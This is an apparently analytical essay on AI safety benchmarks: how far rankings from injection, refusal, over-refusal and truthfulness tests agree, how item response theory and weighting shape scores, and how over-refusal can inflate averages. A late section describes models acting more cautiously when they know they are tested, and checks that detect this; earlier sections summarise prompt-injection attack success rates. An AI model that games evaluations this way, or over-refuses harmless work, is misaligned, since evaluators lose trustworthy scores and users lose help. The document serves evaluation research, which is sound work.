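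The choice of models may explain part of the gap between a near-zero correlation for two safety benchmarks and Epoch's 0.73. Epoch required only five shared models for each pair of benchmarks, and with five models the 95% confidence interval around 0.73 runs from −0.43 to 0.98. Epoch also warns that benchmarks covering many years of models tend to agree. METR's time-horizon test, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete, includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would rank Claude Opus 4.5 above GPT-2 XL.

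A gap between generations of models can produce a high correlation by itself. Suppose ten new models all beat ten old ones on two benchmarks, and the benchmarks agree about nothing else. The variance of the 20 ranks is (20² − 1)/12, or 33.25, and the gap between the generations accounts for 25 of it. Spearman's rho would therefore average 25/33.25, or 0.75, slightly above Epoch's median. Among the ten new models it would average zero, so a company choosing between them couldn't use a model's rank on one benchmark to predict its rank on the other. The panel of models used to compare benchmarks should therefore resemble the set the reader is choosing from.

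The choice of statistic also affects the result. In the same example there are 190 pairs of models. The benchmarks agree on the 100 pairs with one model from each generation and on about half of the other 90, so Kendall's tau would average 100/190, or 0.53. A researcher who counted anything above 0.6 as agreement would find it with rho but not with tau. *BenchBench* (Perlitz et al., 2024) makes the general point that conclusions about whether benchmarks agree depend on choices in the analysis.

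Desai and colleagues found that capability benchmarks agree more than safety benchmarks do even on a single panel of models, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference.

Scores can also change a lot without much change in the models' order. Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. Accuracies fell, but the models largely kept their order. The documentation of Inspect Evals, a public collection of benchmarks for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, includes a similar example with only two models. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 47.7% of the time in the original AgentDojo and 31.4% of the time in the Inspect version. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rates were 7.3% and 8.5%. Claude was safer in both versions, but comparing one model's score from the original with the other's from the Inspect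 version would give the wrong gap between them.

### Eighteen models on tests of three behaviours

*Safety, or Just Capability?* tests whether one agent-safety score can replace another. It ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, made by nine developers, using each benchmark's official code. The tests comprised the 571 records in the current version of R-Judge, 300 InjecAgent cases, 44 AgentHarm tasks and 100 AgentDojo cases. Only five models have AgentDojo scores, too few for a useful ranking, but 18 have scores on the other three benchmarks.

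Those three test different behaviours: recognising unsafe conduct in records of other agents, resisting injections, and not carrying out harmful tasks. For R-Judge, the main comparison uses specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly calls safe, since the benchmark's usual score can reward a model that calls everything unsafe. Four of the models show how much a rank can change (higher scores are safer, and ranks out of 18 are in parentheses):

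| Model | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | R-Judge specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 (1st) | 0.32 (17th) | 0.04 (18th) |
| Nova-Lite | 0.76 (5th) | 0.88 (5th) | 0.94 (2nd) |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.42 (13th) | 0.94 (1st) | 0.79 (6th) |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.35 (15th) | 0.34 (16th) | 0.80 (5th) |

Nova-Lite is the only model in the top five on all three benchmarks. Someone choosing a model by AgentHarm alone would pick Llama-3.1-8B, which followed about two thirds of the injections that produced a usable response.

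Lack of skill can't fully explain Llama-3.1-8B's first place. AgentHarm does give a lower harm score to an agent that fails at the task, and this model correctly answered only 30% of the questions in GPQA, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. But Mistral-Nemo and Mixtral-8x22B had similar GPQA results and were among the least safe models on AgentHarm.

Spearman's rho, calculated from the published scores, is 0.38 between InjecAgent and R-Judge specificity and −0.24 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. The study reports +0.02 between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm. Kendall's W for all three is 0.37, barely above the average of 0.33 expected for three unrelated rankings. The intervals for all three correlations include zero, but the one for InjecAgent and R-Judge specificity reaches 0.72, so 18 models are too few to rule out fairly strong agreement between those two.

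Across 18 models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety had a correlation of +0.02. The researchers had earlier found a correlation of −0.64 across their first seven models, which looked like a trade-off. It would have been easy to explain, since a cautious model might refuse more harmful tasks and also see danger in harmless records. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, which is about the share expected from unrelated rankings of seven models.

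Even the result for 18 models depends on which models are included. When the researchers left out one developer at a time, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39. Recalculating from the published scores gives the same two extremes, −0.22 without OpenAI's six models and +0.39 without Meta's three. Two of the Meta models were near the top on AgentHarm and at the bottom on R-Judge, which lowers the correlation.

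The study has other limits. Each model ran only once per benchmark, so the study did not measure variation between runs. On InjecAgent, one model gave usable responses to just 38.7% of the cases, and the main scores exclude unusable responses. The researchers planned each stage after seeing the results of the previous one, and they describe the whole analysis as exploratory.

### Comparing the scores with other results

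A safety score might be useful even if it disagrees with other benchmarks, provided that it predicts something else of interest. *Safety, or Just Capability?* therefore includes three outside comparisons:

- success on 40 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, where an agent deals with a simulated customer over several turns;
- avoiding blackmail and leaks in 100 decisions set in fictional scenarios;
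- safe responses to 50 forbidden requests, each sent with three different jailbreaks.

Capability may improve a model's results on both a safety benchmark and an outside test, so the researchers adjusted for it. They measured capability as the average of standardised results on GPQA and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They ranked the models on safety score, outside result and capability, then fitted one line predicting the safety ranks from the capability ranks and another predicting the outside ranks from the capability ranks. The differences between the actual and predicted ranks are the part that capability doesn't account for, and the adjusted correlation is the correlation between the two sets of differences.

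Models that scored higher on the two knowledge tests used to measure capability tended to do better on the customer-service tasks (correlation +0.60) and worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks (−0.44). After adjusting for capability, none of the three safety scores was clearly related to task success, with no correlation larger than 0.23 in either direction. This is weak evidence of no relationship, because the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more. The knowledge tests are also a narrow measure of capability for agents, which have to plan and use tools as well.

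The correlation between R-Judge and avoiding blackmail and leaks also fell as the panel grew, from +0.41 with 18 models to +0.23 with 25. The adjusted correlation between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test was much stronger, at +0.72. Both measure compliance with harmful requests, so that result belongs with the evidence on tests of the same behaviour.

### Re-examining the twelve-model study

Li and colleagues' W of 0.10 comes from 12 newer models. They ran 50 AgentHarm tasks, 50 InjecAgent cases and 50 injections in each of five AgentDojo workspaces. One model could not complete AgentHarm, and only five models completed the fifth workspace. For InjecAgent, they used the version with the extra sentence telling the agent to ignore earlier instructions, because most models had attack success rates near zero without it. They took scores for the fourth benchmark, ODCV-Bench, from its published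 results. It has 40 scenarios where performance targets pressure an agent to break ethical, legal or safety rules.

The p-value was 0.94, so unrelated rankings would produce a W at least this high 94% of the time. Li and colleagues found no evidence of agreement. The table below gives their scores for the 11 models with complete results, and higher scores mean less safe. The rank totals, which are not in the paper, are the sum of each model's four ranks, where 1 is the safest and tied models get the average of their ranks.

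| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench | Rank total | Rank total with AgentDojo reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 17 | 24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 18.5 | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 19 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 20.5 | 12.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 23 | 30 |
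| GLM-5.1 | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 23.5 | 20.5 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 25 | 25 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 27 | 29 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 27 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 29.5 | 21.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 34 | 44 |

InjecAgent and AgentHarm barely rank these 11 models. On InjecAgent, ten tie at 0.00, and Grok's 0.02 is a single successful attack in 50. Only Llama 4 Maverick did clearly worse, at 0.42, but it was left out of the calculation of W because it has no AgentHarm score. AgentHarm separates Grok from the rest, but the confidence intervals of the other ten all overlap.

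With so many ties, W needs a correction. For every group of t tied models on a benchmark, calculate t³ − t, and call the sum of these values T. With m benchmarks, n models and S for the sum of squared deviations of the rank totals, the formula becomes

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n) − mT).

The ten-way tie on InjecAgent adds 990 to T, and the other ties add 78 in total. S is 267, so W is 3,204/(21,120 − 4,272), or 0.19.

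This is higher than the published 0.10, and rounding in the table can explain only part of the difference. The treatment of ties may also contribute, since Li and colleagues describe a tie correction for their pairwise correlations but not for W. If software put the ten tied models in an arbitrary order instead of giving them an average rank, W could be anything from 0.07 to 0.33. Either way, the result is close to 0.25, the average W for four unrelated rankings.

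### Which way does the AgentDojo column run?

The AgentDojo scores may not run in the same direction as the others, which would be a more serious problem. In Debenedetti and colleagues' original version, a high "security" value would mean that many attacks succeeded. Li and colleagues subtracted this value from one, which would then give the share of attacks that failed.

But Li and colleagues ran the Inspect version, which could define security differently. The Inspect Evals documentation describes it as whether the agent "avoided executing the attacker's malicious goal", which would make the subtraction correct, but the same line also calls it the targeted attack success rate, which would make the subtraction wrong. Either the scoring code or the score from one run in which the agent plainly ignored the injection would show which definition applies.

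Some of the AgentDojo scores would make more sense if the column were reversed. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted every injection on InjecAgent, but according to the printed scores they followed nearly every one on AgentDojo. In the published results for the Inspect version of AgentDojo, which use its default attack, the much older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an attack success rate of 8.5%.

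Li and colleagues offer another explanation, that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including injected ones. Debenedetti and colleagues provide some support for this, as they found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Llama 4 Maverick's results are also weak evidence against a reversal. If there were a reversal, its attack success rate on AgentDojo would be only 0.08, even though it was by far the worst model on InjecAgent.

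Li and colleagues also point out that the models came out in a similar order in four of the AgentDojo workspaces, with tau between 0.76 and 0.92. This agreement is good evidence that the scores are not mostly noise, but it can't show which end of the scale is safe, because reversing the scores in every workspace would leave the correlations unchanged.

The direction matters a great deal for the conclusion. With the column reversed, S rises from 267 to 784 and W from 0.19 to 0.56. Unrelated rankings would produce a W that high only about 1% of the time. Grok, the safest model on AgentDojo as printed, would become the least safe of the 11 on all four benchmarks. The strongest pairwise result would change sign too. Li and colleagues report a tau of −0.53 between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, which would become +0.53. (Its p-value of 0.016 misses the threshold of 0.05/6, or 0.008, that their correction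 for testing six pairs sets for the strongest result.)

However, much of the agreement in the reversed version depends on one model, Grok, whose rank total accounts for 400 of the 784. Without Grok, all the remaining models tie on InjecAgent, so that benchmark has to be dropped too. For the other ten models and three benchmarks, W is 0.22 as printed and 0.48 with AgentDojo reversed. Unrelated rankings would average 0.33 and reach 0.48 about one time in six.

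AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench are the only pair unaffected by either the ties on InjecAgent or the uncertainty about AgentDojo. Spearman's rho between them is 0.30 for the 11 models and 0.06 for the ten that remain without Grok, with an interval from −0.59 to 0.66. The twelve-model study is therefore compatible with both no agreement and substantial agreement between these two behaviours. Until someone settles the direction of the AgentDojo scores, it is unwise to cite the W of 0.10 as evidence that safety benchmarks are unrelated.

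### Tests of the same behaviour

*Safety, or Just Capability?* reports a correlation of +0.72 between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test, the clearest sign that two separate tests can agree. AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task an agent carries out, and the jailbreak test scores responses to forbidden requests in a chat. Models that did well on one tended to do well on the other, even after adjusting for knowledge. The estimate is imprecise, though. If the 19 models were independent, the interval would run from about 0.4 to 0.9. When the researchers resampled whole developers instead of single models, it ran from 0.17 to 0.97.

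Agreement among AgentDojo's workspaces was also high, but this is an easier test to pass. The workspaces have different tools and tasks but share the same software, scoring method and, by default, attack message. The wording of that message can matter a lot. In one experiment by Debenedetti and colleagues, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 45.8% of the time when the message addressed "the model" and 23.7% when it called the model Claude. Two injection benchmarks with different messages could therefore easily agree less than two workspaces do.

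Desai and colleagues, however, found that even refusal benchmarks often disagree with one another. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) also found that the rankings of small language models changed considerably between tests of harmful requests.

Shaik and colleagues tested 26 open models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on modest hardware. Four of the five test suites use harmful requests: AirBench (5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies), SALAD-Bench (21,318 prompts), 400 prompts from HarmBench, and Simple Safety Tests (100 short and obviously unsafe prompts). The fifth is BBQ, the multiple-choice test of social bias. Gemma 2-2B did well on HarmBench, AirBench and BBQ, but Llama 3.2 led on Simple Safety Tests. The order of the models was more stable on Simple Safety Tests and BBQ than on the other three, which the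 researchers attribute partly to shorter and simpler prompts.

These disagreements may be weak evidence about the models' safety. The judge gave each response 1 if it was safe, 0 if it was harmful and 0.5 if it was ambiguous. Small models often produced text that was neither harmful nor a refusal, including gibberish, and ambiguous scores dominated. The ranking can depend on how an analyst treats these scores. Suppose that 60% of model E's responses are safe, 10% ambiguous and 30% harmful, while model F's figures are 40%, 56% and 4%. F has the higher average score, 0.68 compared with 0.65, but E ranks higher if only clearly safe responses count. F may have produced fewer harmful responses mainly because much of its text was incoherent.

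SALAD-Bench's judge estimates the probability that a response is unsafe, and Shaik and colleagues converted these estimates to the three-point scale using separate cut-offs for each model. The same estimate could therefore count as safe for one model and ambiguous for another, which could alter the ranking even if the models behaved identically. On BBQ, a small DeepSeek model had an accuracy near zero because it often wrote words such as "Okay" instead of choosing A, B or C.

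Large models give fewer incoherent answers, so the problem is probably less severe for them. But the small-model results show that covering the same subject is not enough for two benchmarks to agree. Their judges must also be able to classify the responses, and the models must be able to answer the prompts.

The studies give no good reason to use a score from one test family in place of a score from another. The best of them, with 18 models, found correlations from −0.24 to +0.38. These estimates are too imprecise to prove that the behaviours are unrelated, but using one score in place of another requires evidence that they agree, and so far there is little. Within a family, agreement has ranged from strong to absent, so it makes sense to treat two refusal benchmarks, or two injection benchmarks, as interchangeable only after they have ranked a relevant panel of models alike.

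The company choosing an email agent therefore still needs an injection test. If it has only two or three candidates, it will learn very little from a correlation between benchmarks, and it would do better to run all the candidates on a second injection test with differently worded attacks and see whether the same model scores best.

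## Choosing a set of benchmarks and combining their scores

The email company cares about more than injections, so it will need several benchmarks. It might list four behaviours: ignoring instructions from strangers, keeping one customer's data away from another, refusing harmful requests from employees, and answering harmless requests that sound harmful. A good set has at least one benchmark for each behaviour. If the set has three benchmarks for one behaviour and one for another, a plain average of the scores gives the first behaviour three times the weight of the second.

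Names are a poor guide to which benchmarks duplicate each other. A quick check is to compare their prompts, as *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) did by clustering them by meaning. But two benchmarks with similar prompts can still score different behaviours, so it is better to look at how models respond. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues did this by running up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total.

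### Item response theory

A percentage score treats all items alike. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, also estimates how hard each item is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The version used in the study is the two-parameter model:

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

P is the probability that a model gives the response that earns credit on an item. θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, meaning how sharply P rises as θ passes b. When θ equals b, P is 0.5.

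For an item with b = 1 and a = 2, a model with θ = 0 responds safely with probability σ(−2) ≈ 0.12, and a model with θ = 2 does so with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.88. If a were only 0.5, the probabilities would be 0.38 and 0.62, and a single response would be much weaker evidence of which model produced it.

On a refusal benchmark, a high θ (traditionally called "ability") means only that a model tends to refuse. Differences in θ can also exaggerate differences in behaviour. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to 1,000 prompts that people had written to provoke harmful responses. Scores of 0.957 and 0.999, or about 43 failures and one, corresponded to θ values nearly five units apart.

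### Which benchmarks measure the same thing

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the model to each benchmark separately, which gave every language model eight ability estimates. They then correlated the estimates across the 134 language models with complete results. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively (between −0.67 and −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, the harder subset of OR-Bench, which rewards answering harmless requests.

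Factor analysis looks for a few underlying dimensions, or factors, that would reproduce such a table of correlations. Each benchmark has a loading on a factor, which works like a correlation with it. With one factor, the predicted correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.95 for HarmBench, 0.94 for SORRY-Bench and −0.75 for OR-Bench-Hard (invented numbers) would give 0.89 for the first two and about −0.71 for each of them with OR-Bench-Hard, close to the real values. But one factor can't explain all the correlations, because TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful questions, correlate at 0.52 even though both are only weakly related to strictness about refusals.

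One factor explained 47% of the variance in the ability estimates, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The study settled on three:

| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks judge responses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Adversarial Humanities Benchmark (AHB); OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity program for TruthfulQA, a classifier for Do-Not-Answer |
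| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching fixed strings of text |

Scores on capability benchmarks are more strongly correlated with each other than scores on safety benchmarks are. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75% of the variance in scores across ten capability benchmarks and 156 models.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their factor names summarise the loadings and are not validated concepts. Some of the groupings are odd. Do-Not-Answer is meant to test refusal, but it was grouped with TruthfulQA. AdvBench also consists of harmful requests, but it was grouped with Health-ORSC, a set of health prompts. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only benchmarks in the study scored by string matching, so their shared factor, "contextual harm", may partly reflect the scoring method. Desai and colleagues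 found that a shared scoring format predicts agreement between benchmarks, which makes this more plausible.

The number of factors is also uncertain. On a standard measure of fit, which should be at least 0.95, two factors scored 0.88 and three scored 0.97. However, one version of another common test supported two factors, as did one criterion when the researchers analysed individual items instead of benchmark-level estimates. They conclude that there are at least two factors but that they cannot cleanly decide between two and three. Someone choosing benchmarks can safely separate refusal strictness from truthfulness, since those factors correlated at only 0.01, but should be more careful about treating contextual harm as a third behaviour.

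The factors also depend on which benchmarks went into the analysis. None of the eight benchmarks tests prompt injection or an agent's use of tools, so the email company can't conclude that three scores would cover its needs. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found no common factor among agent benchmarks.

These results mean that HarmBench and SORRY-Bench should count as one entry on the company's list. The company could run the one whose topics are more relevant, or run both and average their scores. OR-Bench-Hard needs its own entry because it detects the opposite failure, even though its strong negative correlation means that it lies on the same dimension.

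### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

Training that makes a model reject harmful requests more often can also make it refuse harmless ones more often, which is called over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", an ordinary programming question.

*OPIUM* (2026) shows the trade-off within a single model. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to make it refuse more often. The attack success rate on 320 HarmBench requests fell from 32.5% to 14.1%, but the share of harmless requests that the model answered in full also fell, from 56.3% to 38.4%. The paper's own method raised full answers to 61.3% and lowered the attack success rate to 27.5%. Both numbers are better than the original model's, so the trade-off isn't inevitable, but the attack success rate fell much less than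 it did with the first adjustment.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found no trade-off between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 open models. The correlation between the two was −0.03, whereas a trade-off would make it strongly negative. Some models did well on both measures and others did badly on both. On OR-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe responses to 0.16% of toxic ones. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe responses to 11.7% of the toxic ones.

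The study could have missed a trade-off for two reasons. It covered only 21 models, so the 95% interval around its correlation of −0.03 runs from about −0.46 to 0.41. Several models also had almost no unsafe responses, which leaves little variation to correlate with over-refusal. Qwen2.5-7B's unsafe response rate was 0.16%, compared with 32.5% on HarmBench in *OPIUM*, so the OR-Bench test was probably too easy or its judge too lenient to separate many of the models. The correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 in the larger study are better evidence that strict models usually over-refuse. But there are exceptions, so a refusal score can't replace a measurement of over-refusal.

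It therefore makes sense to pair every refusal benchmark with a test of over-refusal, preferably on the same topics. In FORTRESS, a benchmark from Scale Labs, every adversarial prompt has a harmless counterpart.

### What a plain average rewards

Suppose that a publisher averages five benchmarks for three models. The first, Refuser, declines every request. Its TruthfulQA score is perfect, like that of the model that answers only "No comment". The scores are invented, and higher is better throughout:

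| Benchmark | Refuser | Cautious | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| SORRY-Bench | 100 | 80 | 55 |
| AHB | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 0 | 70 | 95 |
| TruthfulQA | 100 | 70 | 75 |
| **Plain average** | **80** | **76** | **67** |

A useless model ranks first because three of the five benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests. Refusing them therefore has 60% of the weight, while answering harmless requests has 20%.

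The first repair is to give each behaviour one score. Averaging the three refusal benchmarks gives 100 for Refuser, 80 for Cautious and 55 for Permissive. The publisher then has to choose weights for the three behaviours and state them:

| Weights: refusing harmful requests / answering harmless ones / truthfulness | Refuser | Cautious | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 20 / 20 (the plain average) | 80 | 76 | 67 |
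| Equal | 67 | 73 | 75 |
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 70 | 75 | 71 |

Refuser comes last under both new sets of weights, but the order of the other two depends on which set is used. With truthfulness fixed at 20% of the weight, Cautious leads when refusing harmful requests has more than 42%, and Permissive leads when it has less. Publishing this threshold is more informative than publishing only the winner, because readers can see which side of it their own priorities fall on.

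Weighting alone doesn't rule out a useless model. Refuser's total is always 100 minus the weight on answering harmless requests, so it does well whenever that weight is small. A minimum standard for answering harmless requests would exclude Refuser before anyone adds up the scores. For example, *C-ΔΘ* (2026), a paper on training models to refuse selectively, counts a method as fit for deployment only if the model refuses at most 10% of harmless requests.

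Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had a related problem with real data when they averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard as published. The scores partly cancelled out because OR-Bench-Hard runs in the opposite direction to the other two. A test of 25 well-chosen items reproduced the resulting ranking with a correlation of 0.79, which rose to 0.96 after they reversed OR-Bench-Hard. The reversed average measures strictness more consistently, but it rewards over-refusal, and Refuser would score 100 on every part of it. It is better to keep OR-Bench-Hard as published and report it separately when ranking models by desirable behaviour.

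### HELM Safety

HELM Safety is a real suite that uses a plain average. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, in *HELM Safety*, launched it at Stanford University in 2024 because developers were reporting narrow and inconsistent sets of safety results. They listed six kinds of risk, from violence to deception, and picked five benchmarks to cover them:

- HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, which contain unsafe requests;
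- Anthropic Red Team, attacks from conversations in which testers tried to provoke harmful responses;
- BBQ, on social bias;
- XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that resemble them.

BBQ's score is the share of correct multiple-choice answers. For the other four, two language models judged each response and the suite averaged their ratings. Each benchmark's score runs from 0 to 1, where higher means safer, and the headline score is the mean of the five. The Future of Life Institute (2025), in *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark*, collected these results for six models, all of which newer ones have since replaced:

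| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | Anthropic Red Team | BBQ | XSTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
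| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

Equally weighted benchmarks don't have equal influence on a ranking if only one of them separates the models. Grok-4 responded safely to only about 40% of HarmBench but still averaged 0.84 across the five benchmarks. Every model scores close to the maximum on the other four, so HarmBench largely determines the order and accounts for about four fifths of the gap between GPT-5 and Grok-4.

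Three of the five benchmarks reward refusing unsafe requests, and only part of XSTest penalises over-refusal. A model that refused every request on the four judged benchmarks but answered BBQ as well as Grok-4 would need to score only 0.25 on XSTest to match Grok-4's average. Refusing XSTest's unsafe requests would earn it some of that score.

A second suite can add little. AirBench, which also tests how models respond to harmful requests, ranked the same six models in the same order, according to the scores in Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025). Their AirBench scores were much more spread out, from 0.40 to 0.93. AirBench could reasonably replace the refusal tests where scores are near the ceiling, but adding it to the average as a sixth benchmark would count refusal yet again.

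HELM Safety is now mainly a historical record. Under the *Maintenance Mode Policy* of Stanford CRFM, the research centre that built HELM, volunteers have maintained the software since June 1, 2026, and the leaderboards accept no new evaluations. Stanford's AIMS lab lists several of the component tests as saturated, including *XSTest* and *SimpleSafetyTests*. Kaiyom and colleagues had already noted in 2024 that high scores suggested possible saturation, and warned that the suite could not certify any model as safe.

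### What shorter tests save

Running a full set of benchmarks is expensive, and many items provide almost no information because nearly all models pass them or nearly all fail them. In the two-parameter model, an item provides a²P(1 − P) units of information about a model. For a model with θ = 1, the earlier item with a = 2 and b = 1 provides 4 × 0.25 = 1 unit. The version with a = 0.5 provides only 0.06, so it would take 16 such items to provide as much. The standard error of θ is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information.

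A short fixed test gives every model the same informative items. An adaptive test chooses items for each model separately. After each response, it updates its estimate of the model's ability, θ, and picks the next item to give the most information at that value.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested both kinds on models they had left out when fitting the items. With about ten items, adaptive selection estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than random selection. The resulting rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with those from the full benchmarks, and the tests used 97% to 99% fewer items. The advantage over random selection shrank quickly with more items, and at 50 items random selection estimated the score at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

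Spagliardi and colleagues found an even larger reduction in test length on AirBench, where six adaptively chosen items out of 5,694 produced a ranking of ten new models that had a correlation of 0.91 with the full benchmark's. On HarmBench, however, random items did about as well as adaptively chosen ones. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, about 556 random items reached a correlation of 0.90, but the adaptive method did not reach that even with 3,000. Anyone planning a short test should therefore compare it with a random sample of the same size.

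The savings also exclude the work of finding the informative items, which requires first running the whole benchmark on many models. That work is worthwhile for a developer who tests every training checkpoint, but a company comparing two models once may as well run the full benchmark.

A short test can reproduce a benchmark's ranking of models and still estimate their scores imprecisely. The 25-item truthfulness test estimated TruthfulQA scores with a typical error of 5.2 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for random items. That is precise enough to detect a large change after an update, but not to separate two models 3 points apart. Ten items are also too few to show which of SORRY-Bench's 44 topics a model handles badly.

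A short test chosen using existing models may work less well on new ones. Spagliardi and colleagues stress that an item's difficulty and discrimination depend on which models are tested. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) chose items from capability benchmarks using weaker models, then tested the strongest 30% of models. Random selection beat all but one of the other methods. A developer whose new model is much safer or more capable than its predecessors therefore has good reason to return to a random sample or the full set. Any doubts about whether the full benchmark predicts behaviour in real use also apply to the short test, however well it reproduces the full benchmark's results.

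### Detecting answers altered for a test

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and a model that then behaves more cautiously will get a misleadingly good score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked whether item response theory could detect this. They used a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request) to tell models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to all 196 HarmBench items in the test, only to the category of harm where the model was weakest, or only to requests containing a trigger phrase.

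The first check, called person-fit, looks for an improbable pattern of answers. A model with θ = 0 should rarely pass an item with b = 3 and a = 2 (the probability is 0.2%) and should nearly always pass one with b = −2. If it often does the reverse, something other than ordinary ability is affecting its answers. The researchers set the threshold so that the check would wrongly flag 10% of unaltered models. It then caught 90% of the runs with extra caution in one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of the runs with extra caution everywhere, because a uniformly cautious model looks much like a naturally strict one.

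The second check compares the model's current ability, θ, with an earlier estimate. When a model was cautious on every item, θ rose by a median of 1.69, which multiplies the odds of a refusal by about five on an item with a = 1. This check caught 84% of the uniformly cautious runs. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of each kind of altered run. However, the second check works only if the earlier estimate came from the model's normal behaviour.

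A flag is a reason to investigate, not proof that a model altered its answers. If five of 100 models were cautious in one category or after a trigger phrase, person-fit would catch nearly all five and also flag about ten honest models. These detection rates are rough because each combination of prompt wording and scope had only 10 or 11 runs. The researchers used prompts to alter the models, and they caution that a model trained or motivated to evade detection could be harder to catch.

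A third check is to compare a model's responses to individual items with a stored record of its earlier responses. For one model available online, responses differed from those recorded two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, compared with the 2.0% expected from ordinary variation. The model's behaviour had changed under the same name, so anyone averaging old and new scores should first check that they come from the same system.

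### One headline number or a profile

A single score is useful to a buyer who has to choose one model, and few readers will study eight columns of scores. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a Risk Index that ranks frontier models by their average result on six tests of high-risk behaviour. The center runs all the tests itself, so every model is tested under the same conditions. A formula fixed in advance also makes it harder for a developer to highlight whichever test its model came first on.

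The statistical case for averaging is strongest when the tests measure one behaviour. If m benchmarks have an average correlation of r with one another, the reliability of their average is roughly

m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r).

The formula for the reliability of two halves of a benchmark extends to an average of scores from several benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.57 within a group of five harm benchmarks, which gives a reliability of 0.87. For all eight benchmarks as published, the average correlation was only 0.10, which gives a reliability of 0.47. The average score on the five harm benchmarks therefore measures something fairly stable, but the average on all eight would change a great deal if somebody swapped in eight other benchmarks of similar variety.

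One reason to report a profile, with one score for each behaviour, is that strength in one area often can't make up for weakness in another. An agent that obeys strangers' instructions is dangerous even if it is truthful. Users also have different needs, and a profile lets them apply their own weights, which they can't do with only a total score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting distinct abilities separately, justifying the weights in any combined score, and checking whether a new benchmark adds anything to the existing ones.

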